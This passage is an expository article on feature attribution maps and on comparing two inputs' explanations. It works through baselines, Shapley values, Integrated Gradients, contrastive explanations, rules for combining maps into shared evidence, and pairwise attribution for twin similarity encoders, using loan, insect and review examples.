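# Comparing attribution maps across two inputs: shared evidence and contrastive explanations

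## What does an attribution map measure, and what is asked when two inputs are compared?

An attribution map assigns a number to each feature of an input, such as a column of a loan application, a pixel of a photograph or a word of a sentence. The number is the feature's contribution to a score that a machine-learning model computed for that input. Researchers and engineers use attribution maps to find out why a model produced a particular output. Most methods compute a map for one input at a time, but many questions about a model concern two inputs. A man whose loan application failed may want to know why the model approved his neighbour's. A doctor may want to know what two scans have in common when a model gives both the same diagnosis.

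Some methods combine the attribution maps of two inputs to show evidence that supports the same class in both, and others take differences to show what separates two predictions. The meaning of the result depends on what each map compares its input with, which is easy to overlook because the finished map does not show it.

### Class scores and their maps

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. It computes a number for each class, the class score, and outputs the class with the highest score. Suppose a bank has a very simple classifier with three features: income and debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and years in the current job. Its three class scores are:

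- approve: 2 × income − 3 × debt + years
- refer to a loan officer: income − debt + years
- refuse: 4 × debt

Anna has an income of 5, a debt of 1 and 4 years in her job. The model gives her scores of 11 for approval, 8 for referral and 4 for refusal, so it approves her loan. The approval score is the sum of 10 from income, −3 from debt and 4 from years, and (10, −3, 4) is an attribution map for it. The referral score has a different map, (5, −1, 4). Each map explains the score for one class, so a reader needs to know which class that is.

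Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define an attribution map for networks with several outputs. One picks an output, calculates how much each input feature contributed to it, and arranges the contributions in the shape of the input. The map for a photograph is therefore also an image, usually with red for pixels that raise the output's score and blue for pixels that lower it.

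An input's contribution to a prediction differs from its slope, which is how much the prediction changes per unit of that input. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the slopes and choose the second investment. But if she has 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the first contributes 105,000 of the predicted 115,000 dollars and the second only 10,000. An attribution map shows these contributions, which here rank the investments in the opposite order from the slopes.

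### Why a map needs a baseline

Anna's map (10, −3, 4) is based on an implicit comparison with an applicant who has no income, no debt and no time in the job. Her income contributes 10 points, for example, because an applicant with no income would get 0 points from that term. The bank could just as well compare her with its average applicant, who has, say, an income of 4, a debt of 2 and 4 years in the job, and whose approval score is 6.

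| | Income | Debt | Years | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's values | 5 | 1 | 4 | |
| Map against all zeros | 10 | −3 | 4 | 11 |
| Map against the average applicant | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

The attribution for debt has changed sign. Anna's debt counts against her when she is compared with an applicant who has no debt, but in her favour when she is compared with the average applicant, who owes more. Her years in the job appear only in the first map. Both maps correctly describe the same model's output for Anna.

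The input being explained is compared with a second input, called the baseline. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that a baseline is needed because people blame a cause by considering what would have happened without it. A neural network generally cannot run with a feature missing, so some value has to take the feature's place. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists other common choices, including the average of the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image.

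An all-zeros baseline is convenient, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that it can produce counterintuitive maps, because what zero means can be arbitrary. Suppose a model adds 2 points per degree Celsius. On a 20 °C day, a baseline of 0 °C gives temperature a contribution of 40 points. If an engineer recodes the same model in Fahrenheit and again uses a baseline of 0, the contribution rises to about 76 points, because 0 °F is much colder than 0 °C. An average baseline avoids this problem, but the same paper gives the example of a person of average height and weight, for whom both features then receive exactly zero. Anna's years in the job received no credit for the same reason. In all the methods described below, a feature whose value equals its baseline value gets no credit, however heavily the model relies on it.

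That rule can be useful. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) consider an applicant whom a model has denied a loan. Telling her that her age counted against her doesn't help much, since she cannot lower it, but she can act on an explanation that mentions a missing school diploma. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age receives no attribution. However, they add that someone has to choose the baseline and the reader has to keep it in mind. When no single baseline is an obvious choice, they propose drawing many at random and averaging the resulting maps.

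### Completeness, and what it leaves open

In both rows of the table the contributions add up to Anna's score minus the baseline's score: 11 − 0 and 11 − 6. This property is completeness. For a score f, an input x, a baseline x′ and contributions φ₁ to φₙ, it requires

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′).

Completeness is also called efficiency, local accuracy or summation to delta. Sundararajan and colleagues regard it as a sanity check that the map accounts for the whole score. They also recommend a baseline whose score is close to zero, because the contributions then add up to roughly the input's score and a reader can largely ignore the baseline.

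Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, so a map that gave all 5 points of Anna's advantage over the average applicant to her income would also be complete. Her model is linear, so each term of the formula belongs to one feature and it is clear how to divide the points. The division is less clear when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. A simple example is the product f = x₁ × x₂, with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). Setting either feature to zero reduces the score from 1 to 0, so a map that reported both effects would be (1, 1). Those attributions add up to 2, but completeness requires them to add up to 1.

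Using a different formula does not remove this difficulty. Ancona and colleagues examined when the contributions of a set of features add up to the drop in score from removing the whole set. They proved that, for five common attribution methods, this holds for sets of every size only when the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. A map with one number per feature cannot fully describe an interaction, so every method needs a rule for dividing what several features produce jointly. Two such rules matter most here.

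### The Shapley value with a single baseline

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint cost or payoff among players. To apply it to a model, one starts from the baseline and switches the features to the input's values one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each switch. The order matters when features interact, so one repeats this for every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all the orders.

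To write this as a formula, let S be a set of features, and let v(S) be the score of a hybrid input that takes the features in S from x and all other features from x′. Then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain feature i. The second bracket is the change in score when feature i switches after the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

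Suppose the score is the product x₁ × x₂, and the features switch one at a time from a baseline of (0, 0) to the input (1, 1). Whichever feature switches first leaves the score at 0, and the second raises it to 1. Averaging each feature's gain over the two orders gives the map (1/2, 1/2). Sarpong and Commey use this example to show how much the map depends on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, x₁ already has its final value, so the whole gain goes to x₂ and the map is (0, 1). The first map explains why the score is higher at (1, 1) than at (0, 0), and the second explains why it is higher than at (1, 0).

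Some versions of the Shapley value use no single baseline. They represent a missing feature by averaging the model's output over the training examples that agree with the input on the remaining features. This can give credit to a feature the model ignores. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the function is y², which doesn't depend on the feature x, but in their data x = 5 occurs only with y = 5. Because x = 5 determines y, the averaging method credits x with half of the score's rise above its mean. The single-baseline version gives x no credit. It is also easier to interpret when comparing inputs, because each of its maps compares one definite input with another.

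### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients replaces the separate switches with one smooth journey. All features move together along the straight line from the baseline to the input. At each point on the way one takes the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as a given feature changes, and a feature's contribution is its average gradient times the distance it travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

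The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the rates of change along a path gives the total change.

Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-feature example to show why the gradient at the input alone is not enough. Their score equals x until x = 1 and is flat from there on. At the input x = 2 the gradient is 0, which suggests that x is irrelevant, although the score is 1 there and 0 at the baseline x = 0. Along the path from the baseline to the input, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which equals the change in the score. For the product x₁ × x₂ with the zero baseline, the path runs through the points (α, α), where the gradient for x₁ is α. Its average is 1/2, and Integrated Gradients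 gives the same (1/2, 1/2) as the Shapley value.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value always agree on linear models but can disagree on others. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that outputs the cube of x₁ + x₂. With the input (5, 1) and a zero baseline, there are 216 points to divide between the two features. Integrated Gradients gives them 180 and 36, in the same 5 to 1 proportion as the inputs, while the Shapley value gives them 170 and 46. If the model instead outputs the smaller of its two inputs, then at (1, 3) Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input and the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, call a preference between these two answers "somewhat subjective". Sundararajan and Najmi later showed that each method is the only one to satisfy a particular list of requirements, and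 that the two lists differ in one requirement. The list for Integrated Gradients requires credit to be proportional to the inputs whenever the score depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. The list for the Shapley value requires that raising a feature never lower its credit if the score never falls as that feature rises. A reader with no strong preference between these two requirements has no mathematical reason to choose one method over the other.

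The choice between the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients often depends on practical differences. An exact Shapley value needs the score of every hybrid input, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so large models require sampling. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that Integrated Gradients needs between 20 and 300 gradient computations. However, it only works on models that have gradients, which rules out ensembles of decision trees. The methods also feed the model different artificial inputs. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients uses darker copies of the photograph, while the Shapley value uses patchworks of black and original pixels that may be unlike anything in the training data.

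These choices have large effects in practice. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. So when the maps of two inputs differ, one has to check that the method and the baseline were the same before interpreting the difference.

### One input with two possible outputs, or two inputs

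The baseline determines what a map compares, but not what the person looking at the map wants to know. Philosophers of explanation have long argued that a "why" question usually includes a contrast, often unspoken. In *Contrastive explanation*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2021) applies this work to AI systems and reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber divide explanatory questions into four types. The examples on the right are again from the bank, where Anna's neighbour Ben has also applied.

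| Type | Form of the question | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why does a have property P? | Why did the model approve Anna? |
| P-contrast | Why does a have P rather than Q? | Why did the model approve Anna rather than refer her to an officer? |
| O-contrast | Why does a have P, while b has Q? | Why did the model approve Anna, while it refused Ben? |
| T-contrast | Why does a have P now, but Q at another time? | Why did the model approve Anna now, when it refused her last year? |

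A P-contrast involves one input and two possible outputs, one of which did not happen. For a classifier, the natural quantity to explain is the margin, which is one class's score minus another's. Anna's margin of approval over referral is 11 − 8 = 3. The margin's map against an all-zeros baseline is (5, −2, 0), which is her approval map minus her referral map. Her years in the job contribute 0 because they add the same amount to both scores.

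Several methods called "contrastive" address this one-input question. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) looks for the words in "Can you stop the dog from" that made a language model continue with "barking" instead of "crying". *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) keeps only the information in a biography that leads a classifier to label its subject a dentist rather than a surgeon. It sets the two-input case aside in a footnote.

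An O-contrast compares two inputs and the output each actually produced. Miller calls such questions bi-factual and groups T-contrasts with them, since the model receives Anna's applications from this year and last year as two separate inputs. Some users want answers to these questions. In a study by Wang and colleagues that Miller cites, some intensive-care clinicians working with a diagnostic AI system wanted to see earlier patients with similar symptoms but possibly different diagnoses. In 2021, Miller knew of no work in explainable AI that addressed bi-factual questions.

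### The difference condition

Miller's account of what a good answer to a contrastive question contains builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's difference condition. Under this condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q should name something that helped to cause P and that has no counterpart among the events leading up to Q's failure to happen. It should leave out any cause of P that does have such a counterpart.

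Another philosopher, Temple, had argued that contrasts need no special treatment because "Why P rather than Q?" means "Why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that the two questions demand different amounts of information. Explaining why a barn burned down and did not stay standing would require listing everything that made the fire possible, including the oxygen in the air. But someone who asks why the barn burned down rather than stayed standing wants to hear about the dropped cigarette. Lipton also noted that one can answer a "rather than" question without knowing all the causes of the events. Miller illustrates this with an invented program that identifies arthropods by five features. Someone who knows only that the animal in a picture has four wings cannot give the full cause of the output "bee", but can still explain why the program answered "bee" rather than "fly" by pointing out that a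 fly has two wings.

His main example of a comparison between two inputs uses the same program, which correctly labels one picture as a bee and another as a fly.

| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Miller uses structural causal models, which are sets of equations in which one can set a variable to a different value and work out what follows. A feature value counts as a cause of the output if changing it would have changed the output. By this test, having six legs is a cause of the output "bee", because changing the number to five gives a combination that is not in the program's table, and the program then outputs "unknown". The other four features are causes for the same reason. The number of legs affects the program's output but does not make a real bee a bee, as Miller points out for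 the spider in his table.

Miller's comparison then requires two lists of values for the same features. One list holds values that belong to a cause of "bee" in the bee's picture, and the other holds values that belong to a cause of "fly" in the fly's picture. The lists must have no value in common and be as long as these conditions allow. This leaves the stinger, which the fly lacks, and the wings, of which the bee has four and the fly two. The six legs and the eyes drop out because they are the same in both insects. Miller also proves that changing the remaining features is enough to turn one output into the other. If the bee has the fly's two wings and no stinger, the program outputs "fly".

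Miller concedes that one can hardly prove a definition of this kind correct, but argues that it has the properties other authors expect of a contrastive explanation. In the insect example, it gives the answer most people would give. The definition has two limits that matter for attribution maps. First, the answer omits the six legs, although the program would recognise neither insect without them. Second, the answer names features without weighing them. Changing either the wings or the stinger alone makes the program label the bee "unknown", so the two features interact, and Miller's definition has no rule for dividing the credit between them. An attribution map can assign each feature an amount of credit, for instance by using one input as the baseline for the other.

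### Two complete explanations

A simpler approach would be to explain each output separately. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, the preprint of the same work, objects that this produces "larger and less relevant explanations". He draws two small causal graphs that differ in only a few places. A full attribution has to cover all 25 causes in both graphs, while the difference condition requires only the places where they differ. Similarly, if somebody asks why a program labelled a picture "crow" instead of "magpie", listing beak, feathers, wings and feet is useless, since a magpie has them all. In the published version, he writes that researchers who give two full explanations "consider contrastive questions but not contrastive explanations".

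The objection applies to a pair of attribution maps. Suppose Ben has an income of 2, a debt of 3 and, like Anna, 4 years in his job. His scores are −1 for approval, 3 for referral and 12 for refusal. With a baseline of all zeros, the map of Anna's approval is (10, −3, 4) and the map of Ben's refusal is (0, 12, 0). Ben has six numbers to study, including the 4 points Anna received for her years in the job. He might conclude that she got the loan because she has been in her job longer, although he has been in his just as long.

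How serious the objection is depends on the reader and the question. Miller bases it on Lipton's argument and on psychological research into how people explain things to one another. His paper includes no experiment that gave people one kind of explanation or the other, and he writes that more research with human users is needed. A bank auditor who wants to check everything that went into both decisions may well prefer the two full maps. But they contain more than Ben's question needs, and the extra information misleads him.

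The two inputs need not have different outputs. Miller remarks that one may also ask why two different situations led to the same outcome, which is a sensible question for anyone who expected the outcomes to differ. He still answers it by citing a difference. In his worked example, two versions of a model produce the same output, and his answer is the one equation in which the versions differ, because his definition excludes whatever the two sides have in common. Yet a person who asks why the model approved both Anna and a third applicant will often want to know what counted towards approval in both cases. That may be a feature the difference condition removes, such as four years in the same job. A map meant to highlight such evidence is a shared-evidence map, and it needs a different rule for combining two maps.

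## How can two maps be combined to show evidence that both inputs share?

The most direct way to build a shared-evidence map is to add the two baseline maps. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *i-Algebra*, a framework for explaining neural networks through queries. They argue that most explanation tools return one fixed map, but analysts usually have further questions, such as what two inputs with the same prediction have in common.

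Their framework offers five operations. Identity computes an ordinary attribution map against a baseline. Projection explains only the part of an image inside a window the user chooses, and selection explains the prediction from an earlier layer of the network. The join takes two inputs of the same class, and the anti-join takes two inputs of different classes. Users run these operations with short commands modelled on SQL, a language for querying databases. For example, `select * from f(x) join (select * from f(x'))` computes the join of `x` and `x'`.

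Zhang and colleagues define the join by its purpose, which is to highlight the most informative features that the two inputs share. They then suggest one way to compute it. For inputs a and b and a common baseline x′,

joinᵢ = ε × φᵢ(a; x′) + (1 − ε) × φᵢ(b; x′),

where φᵢ(a; x′) is feature i's Shapley value for input a against the baseline, and ε is a weight between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the join is the average of the two maps. The paper illustrates this case with a pair of horses and a pair of planes from CIFAR10, a collection of very small photographs, and an image classifier called VGG19. Zhang and colleagues present the highlighted pixels as the most important features that both pictures in a pair share. They did not test the join with users, because the tasks in their user study relied on other operations.

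### What an average measures

According to Zhang and colleagues, a large value in the joined map tends to indicate that a feature is important for both predictions. A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose a model has three features and gives two inputs these maps:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the first input | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Map of the second input | 0 | 8 | 2 |
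| Average | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Only feature 3 contributes to both scores, and the average ranks it last. Taking the smaller of the two values for each feature leaves only feature 3.

The reason is that an average mixes agreement with disagreement. For any two attributions r and s,

(r + s)/2 = min(r, s) + |r − s|/2.

When both attributions are positive, the first term on the right is the amount they share, and the second is half the difference between them. Feature 1's 4 points come entirely from the second term.

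A high enough average does guarantee that both attributions are positive. If no attribution in either map exceeds M, any average above M/2 is high enough. In the example, M is 8, and no average exceeds 4. Zhang and colleagues say the join is straightforward to extend to more inputs, but the average needed for this guarantee rises as inputs are added. With ten inputs, it must exceed nine tenths of M to guarantee that the feature supports the class in all ten.

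Averages over whole classes have the same weakness. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) gives the example of a classifier that generally recognises bicycles by their wheels and handlebars.

According to the same paper, if something hides those parts in one photograph, the average explanation is wrong for that photograph even when the classifier is right. Many tools still summarise a model by averaging the absolute values of its maps, a practice that Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) call "makeshift" in *Summarize with Caution*.

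The average of the two maps shows what raises the scores overall. Its values add up to 10, the average amount by which the two scores exceed the baseline's score. But it doesn't separate evidence that both inputs share from evidence that only one of them has.

### Minimum, product and overlap

Besides taking the minimum, one can multiply each feature's two attributions, which gives (0, 0, 4) in the example. One can also keep only the features that rank near the top of both maps. The two highest features are 1 and 3 in the first map and 2 and 3 in the second, so the overlap is feature 3. The result depends on the cut-off, because using only the top feature of each map would leave no overlap.

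For positive attributions, the average, product and minimum belong to one family, the power means:

[(rᵖ + sᵖ)/2]^(1/p).

When p = 1, the power mean is the average of the two scores. As p approaches 0, it approaches the square root of their product, which ranks features in the same order as the product. As p goes to negative infinity, it approaches the minimum. With a lower p, a feature therefore needs more agreement between the maps to score highly. Researchers also pool scores for the internal features of language models. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) released a tool that does this over several rephrasings of one fact, but did not evaluate it.

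Signs matter because an attribution can count against a class as well as for it:

| Attributions in the two maps | Average | Minimum | Product | Minimum with sign check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| −3 and −5 | −4 | −5 | 15 | −3 |
| 6 and −6 | 0 | −6 | −36 | 0 |

In the third row, the feature counts against the class in both inputs, yet its product is the highest in the table. In the last row, the average is the same as for a feature that neither prediction uses, and the plain minimum is negative, which could be misread as the feature counting against the class in both inputs. The last column avoids these errors by taking the value closer to zero when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. An overlap of top-ranked features also needs a check on signs if the ranking ignores them, because 6 and −6 would then count as agreement.

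Differences of scale cause another problem. If the second map were ten times as large, (0, 80, 20), the average would be (4, 40, 11) and would mostly reflect the second input. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) describes both this "dominance" and the cancelling of opposite signs in a related task, averaging scores for the influence of training examples on a language model. It proposes adding ranks or counting votes instead. Scaling up one map doesn't change the overlap of top-ranked features or the order of the products. The minimum tends to follow the smaller map. Dividing each map by its total puts the two on the same scale, but it also makes the map for a barely positive score look as strong as the map for a very confident one.

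Averaging is the least sensitive to noise. If the attributions contain independent random errors of typical size σ, averaging two of them reduces the error to about 0.7σ. If a feature has the same true attribution in both maps and the errors are normally distributed, the minimum underestimates that attribution by 0.56σ on average, so a low error in just one map can hide a shared feature. At a pixel that matters in neither image, the two errors have the same sign half the time, and the sign-checked minimum then shows a little false shared evidence.

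Overlaps also occur by chance. A CIFAR10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the top 5% is about 51 pixels, and two unrelated maps would share two or three of them. The overlap is usually larger in practice, since photographers tend to put the subject in the middle.

Of these rules, only the average preserves completeness. In the first example, the minimum adds up to 2, although each input scores 10 points more than the baseline. For positive attributions, splitting each map into a shared part and a remainder accounts for the other 8 points. The first map is then (0, 0, 2) plus (8, 0, 0), and the second is (0, 0, 2) plus (0, 8, 0). The split also shows that the inputs share only a fifth of their evidence, which the minimum alone does not show. A product is in squared points, so it can't be read as part of a score, and an overlap is only a list of features.

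The sign-checked minimum fits the purpose that Zhang and colleagues set for the join better than their weighted sum does, provided that the maps are on a similar scale and not too noisy. Their framework would allow the change because it specifies what each operation should do but not how to compute it.

### Evidence that both maps miss

No combination rule can recover a feature that is missing from both maps. Suppose the bank also approves Clara, who has an income of 3, no debt and, like Anna, 4 years in her job. Her approval score is 10. The table compares both women with the two baselines used earlier for Anna: all zeros and the bank's average applicant.

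| | Income | Debt | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, against all zeros | 10 | −3 | 4 |
| Clara, against all zeros | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Shared evidence (sign-checked minimum) | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Anna, against the average applicant | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Clara, against the average applicant | −2 | 6 | 0 |
| Shared evidence (sign-checked minimum) | 0 | 3 | 0 |

With a baseline of all zeros, the maps show income and years in the job as evidence that the two women share. With the average applicant as the baseline, they show only low debt. Years in the job still add 4 points to each woman's score, but the average applicant has the same number of years, so the attribution for that feature is zero in both maps and in any sum, minimum or product of them.

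The same thing happens in images. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline does not highlight the black parts of a killer whale. Two photographs of killer whales would therefore appear to share no evidence in the black regions, even if the classifier relied heavily on their colour.

In medicine, the absence of a feature may be a sign of disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) discusses pressure recordings of the oesophagus, in which low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions are absent. A baseline of zeros matches those values, so it suppresses the attribution where a doctor would look for it. If two patients have the same disorder, a shared-evidence map built on that baseline could leave out the evidence that led to both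 diagnoses. Geiger and colleagues instead generate a healthy version of each recording and use it as the baseline.

### Evidence that is not specific to the class

A feature can support the same class in both inputs while supporting other classes just as much. In the bank example, years in the job supports approval and referral equally. To find the shared evidence that favours approval over referral for Anna and Clara, we have to combine maps of the margin between the two classes. With an all-zeros baseline, these maps are (5, −2, 0) for Anna and (3, 0, 0) for Clara, so income is the only shared evidence.

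Image classifiers can have the same problem on a larger scale. *CASE* (2025) compares the top 5% of features in maps for a network's two highest-scoring classes on the same image. At one layer of the DenseNet-201 network, the attribution methods it tested failed to produce distinct maps for the two classes. If the maps for "horse" and "deer" mark the same pixels of a photograph, an overlap between the "horse" maps for two horse photographs may show only where the animals are standing.

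### The same pixel and the same part

In loan applications, a feature such as income means the same thing for every applicant, but a pixel in a photograph is only a position, which may show a horse's ear in one picture and grass in the next. If the join assigns a high value to a pixel in two horse pictures, both maps highlight that position, but it may show a different part of the horse in each. Conversely, a classifier may rely on the ears in both pictures even though the two maps highlight no pixels in common.

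*Less is More* (2024) makes a similar point about grouping attribution maps by their pixels. It gives the example of the Bohemian waxwing's white wing stripe, where maps of the same stripe in two orientations would end up in different groups.

This difficulty mostly goes away when the images line up. Dolci, Cruciani and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Generative Multimodal Neuroimaging-Genomics Framework for Decoding Alzheimer's Disease*, trained a network to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people using brain scans and genetic data. The scans follow a common anatomical template, so a region is the same part of the brain in everyone. They computed Integrated Gradients maps and averaged them within each group. They also applied a strict form of overlap, keeping only those of 55 brain regions whose average attribution passed a threshold in at least 99% of the people tested.

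However, their threshold ignored the signs of the attributions and was applied to patients and healthy people together. The hippocampus passed it with strongly positive attributions in healthy people and strongly negative ones in patients. The rule thus found regions that mattered for nearly everyone, but the separate group averages were needed to show in which direction.

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) combines maps from photographs that do not line up by averaging over named parts instead of pixels. A second model outlines parts such as the eyes and ears in each picture. The method averages the attributions within each part, discards the sign, and then averages the results for each named part across many pictures. In 100 pictures of chihuahuas, the eyes ranked as the most important part.

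Hinns and Martens also tested the method on planted evidence. They added watermarks to random corners of zebra photographs and trained several networks to tell zebras from horses, varying the share of zebra photographs with a watermark. The watermark stood out in the averaged tables once about 15% of the zebra photographs had one, while accuracy on test images stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%. Averaging by pixel would have spread this evidence over four corners. The result is good evidence that averaging by part can reveal a feature that many images share, if the second model outlines the right parts. The problem in the (8, 0, 2) example remains, because a part that matters greatly in a few pictures can still outrank one that matters a little in all of them.

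Another approach applies the product rule to features inside the network. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, wanted to know why neurons in a macaque's brain that respond mainly to pictures of bodies also respond to some objects. They predict a neuron's response as a weighted sum of features that an image network computes. If feature i has weight wᵢ and activation hᵢ, its contribution is wᵢhᵢ. For an object and the most similar picture of a body, with activations h and k, they multiply the two contributions and divide by the lengths of the two lists of contributions:

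βᵢ = (wᵢhᵢ)(wᵢkᵢ) / (‖wh‖ ‖wk‖).

They then trace the features with a high βᵢ back to the pixels of each picture separately, so the matching parts can be in different places. The resulting maps highlight parts of objects that resemble parts of a macaque's body.

Dividing by the lengths removes differences of scale and limits the strength of the maps. When no activation is negative, the values of βᵢ add up to a similarity between 0 and 1, and neither map can be stronger than that similarity. For the contributions (8, 0, 2) and (0, 8, 2), the total is 4/68, or about 0.06, so a pair with this little in common gets very faint maps. The formula has the same problem with signs as the product. Because wᵢ appears twice, a feature that lowers the neuron's response to both pictures also receives a positive βᵢ. *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) uses a similar product for models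 that score the similarity of two images.

### Do the shared features suffice for the class?

A feature highlighted in both inputs may not be enough for the model to recognise the class. One can test this by keeping only the highlighted features and running the model again. Zhang and colleagues report no such test for the join, but two recent methods build it into their search for shared evidence. Both look for sufficient sets of features in each image and then count which sets recur, rather than combining attribution maps.

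Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, divide a photograph into small regions and blur all but a few of them. They search for sets of regions that keep at least 90% of the class score but would fall below 90% if any region were removed. They then name the part each region shows, such as head, wing or beak, by matching the photograph to similar ones that people have labelled. The names were right for about 84% of regions on average. From these, they choose a short list of part combinations that covers as many images of the class as possible, and check how many new images it covers. They caution that the same combination may hold for several classes. For example, "head, wing and beak" describes most birds, even though those regions in a particular photograph may be enough for the model to recognise a bee-eater.

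In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" in place of regions. They erase all but a few concepts from a network's internal representation of an image and look for minimal sets that leave the prediction unchanged. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was enough. In each of the four groups of images in their main experiments, five or fewer sets were enough to cover every image under at least one erasure method. When they split a group at random, the most frequent sets were mostly the same in both halves.

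These results apply only to images whose prediction stayed the same when the network kept every concept in the vocabulary. To make the search feasible, Canizales and colleagues also assume that if a reduced set of concepts gives the network's original prediction, restoring another concept never changes that prediction, and they report evidence for this. Concepts that are sufficient for the model can still be irrelevant to a person. For satellite pictures of annual crops, for example, the most widely shared explanations included "fairy" and "coal".

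A sufficient set may also not exist. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) shows that for some tasks even the whole input is not a sufficient explanation under the paper's definition.

Passing a sufficiency test would not prove that a map shows shared evidence either. Suppose the model in the (8, 0, 2) example adds up its features' contributions. Keeping features 1 and 2, which the average ranks highest, preserves 8 of the 10 points in each input, while keeping feature 3, the only feature the inputs share, preserves 2. The average would score higher because it includes the main evidence for each input, even though neither feature 1 nor feature 2 supports the class in both. A fair test of a shared-evidence map must therefore check each highlighted feature in each input, as well as the set as a whole.

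## How can a similarity score be traced to pairs of features?

The combination rules above start from two scores for the same class, but some models take two inputs and return a single score for how similar those inputs are. Search engines use these models to rank documents against a query, and face-recognition systems use them to match photographs. Because the score depends on both inputs together, its explanation is a table with one number for each pair made up of a feature from the first input and a feature from the second.

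### Twin encoders

Many similarity models are twin encoders, also called Siamese encoders. A neural network, the encoder, turns each input separately into a list of numbers, its embedding. The model then multiplies each number in one embedding by the corresponding number in the other and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product, is the similarity score. Many models also divide it by the lengths of the two embeddings, which gives the cosine.

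Suppose an encoder for very short reviews assigns two numbers to each word and adds them up. "Good" is (2, 0), "bad" is (−1, 0) and "coffee" is (1, 2). The embedding of "good coffee" is then (3, 2), that of "bad coffee" is (0, 2), and their similarity is 3 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4. Taking the dot product word by word splits this score over four pairs:

| | bad | coffee | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **good** | −2 | 2 | 0 |
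| **coffee** | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| **Sum** | −3 | 7 | 4 |

The right-hand column is an attribution map for "good coffee" with the other review held fixed, and the bottom row is a map for "bad coffee". Both maps are complete, but they don't show how the words interact. "Good" gets 0 because its negative score with "bad" cancels its positive score with "coffee". Even together, the two maps don't determine the scores of the pairs. A table with zeros in its first row and −3 and 7 in its second would have the same sums, although "good" would have no effect in that table.

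A word's contribution also depends on what is in the other input. If the second review were also "good coffee", "good" in the first would contribute 6 points instead of 0. The primer *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) therefore concludes that similarity models need second-order attribution, which gives credit to pairs of features.

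### From Integrated Gradients to a table of pairs

Real encoders are not simple sums, so one cannot just multiply out the words. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, solve this by applying the argument behind Integrated Gradients to both inputs. Let a and b be the inputs, a′ and b′ their baselines, and eₖ the k-th number of an embedding. The score is

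f(a, b) = Σₖ eₖ(a) × eₖ(b).

With one input, Integrated Gradients divides up a single difference in score. With two, the starting point is a difference of differences:

f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′).

This is the gain from replacing a′ with a when b is present, minus the same gain when b′ is present instead. Anything a contributes regardless of b cancels out, which leaves what the two inputs contribute jointly.

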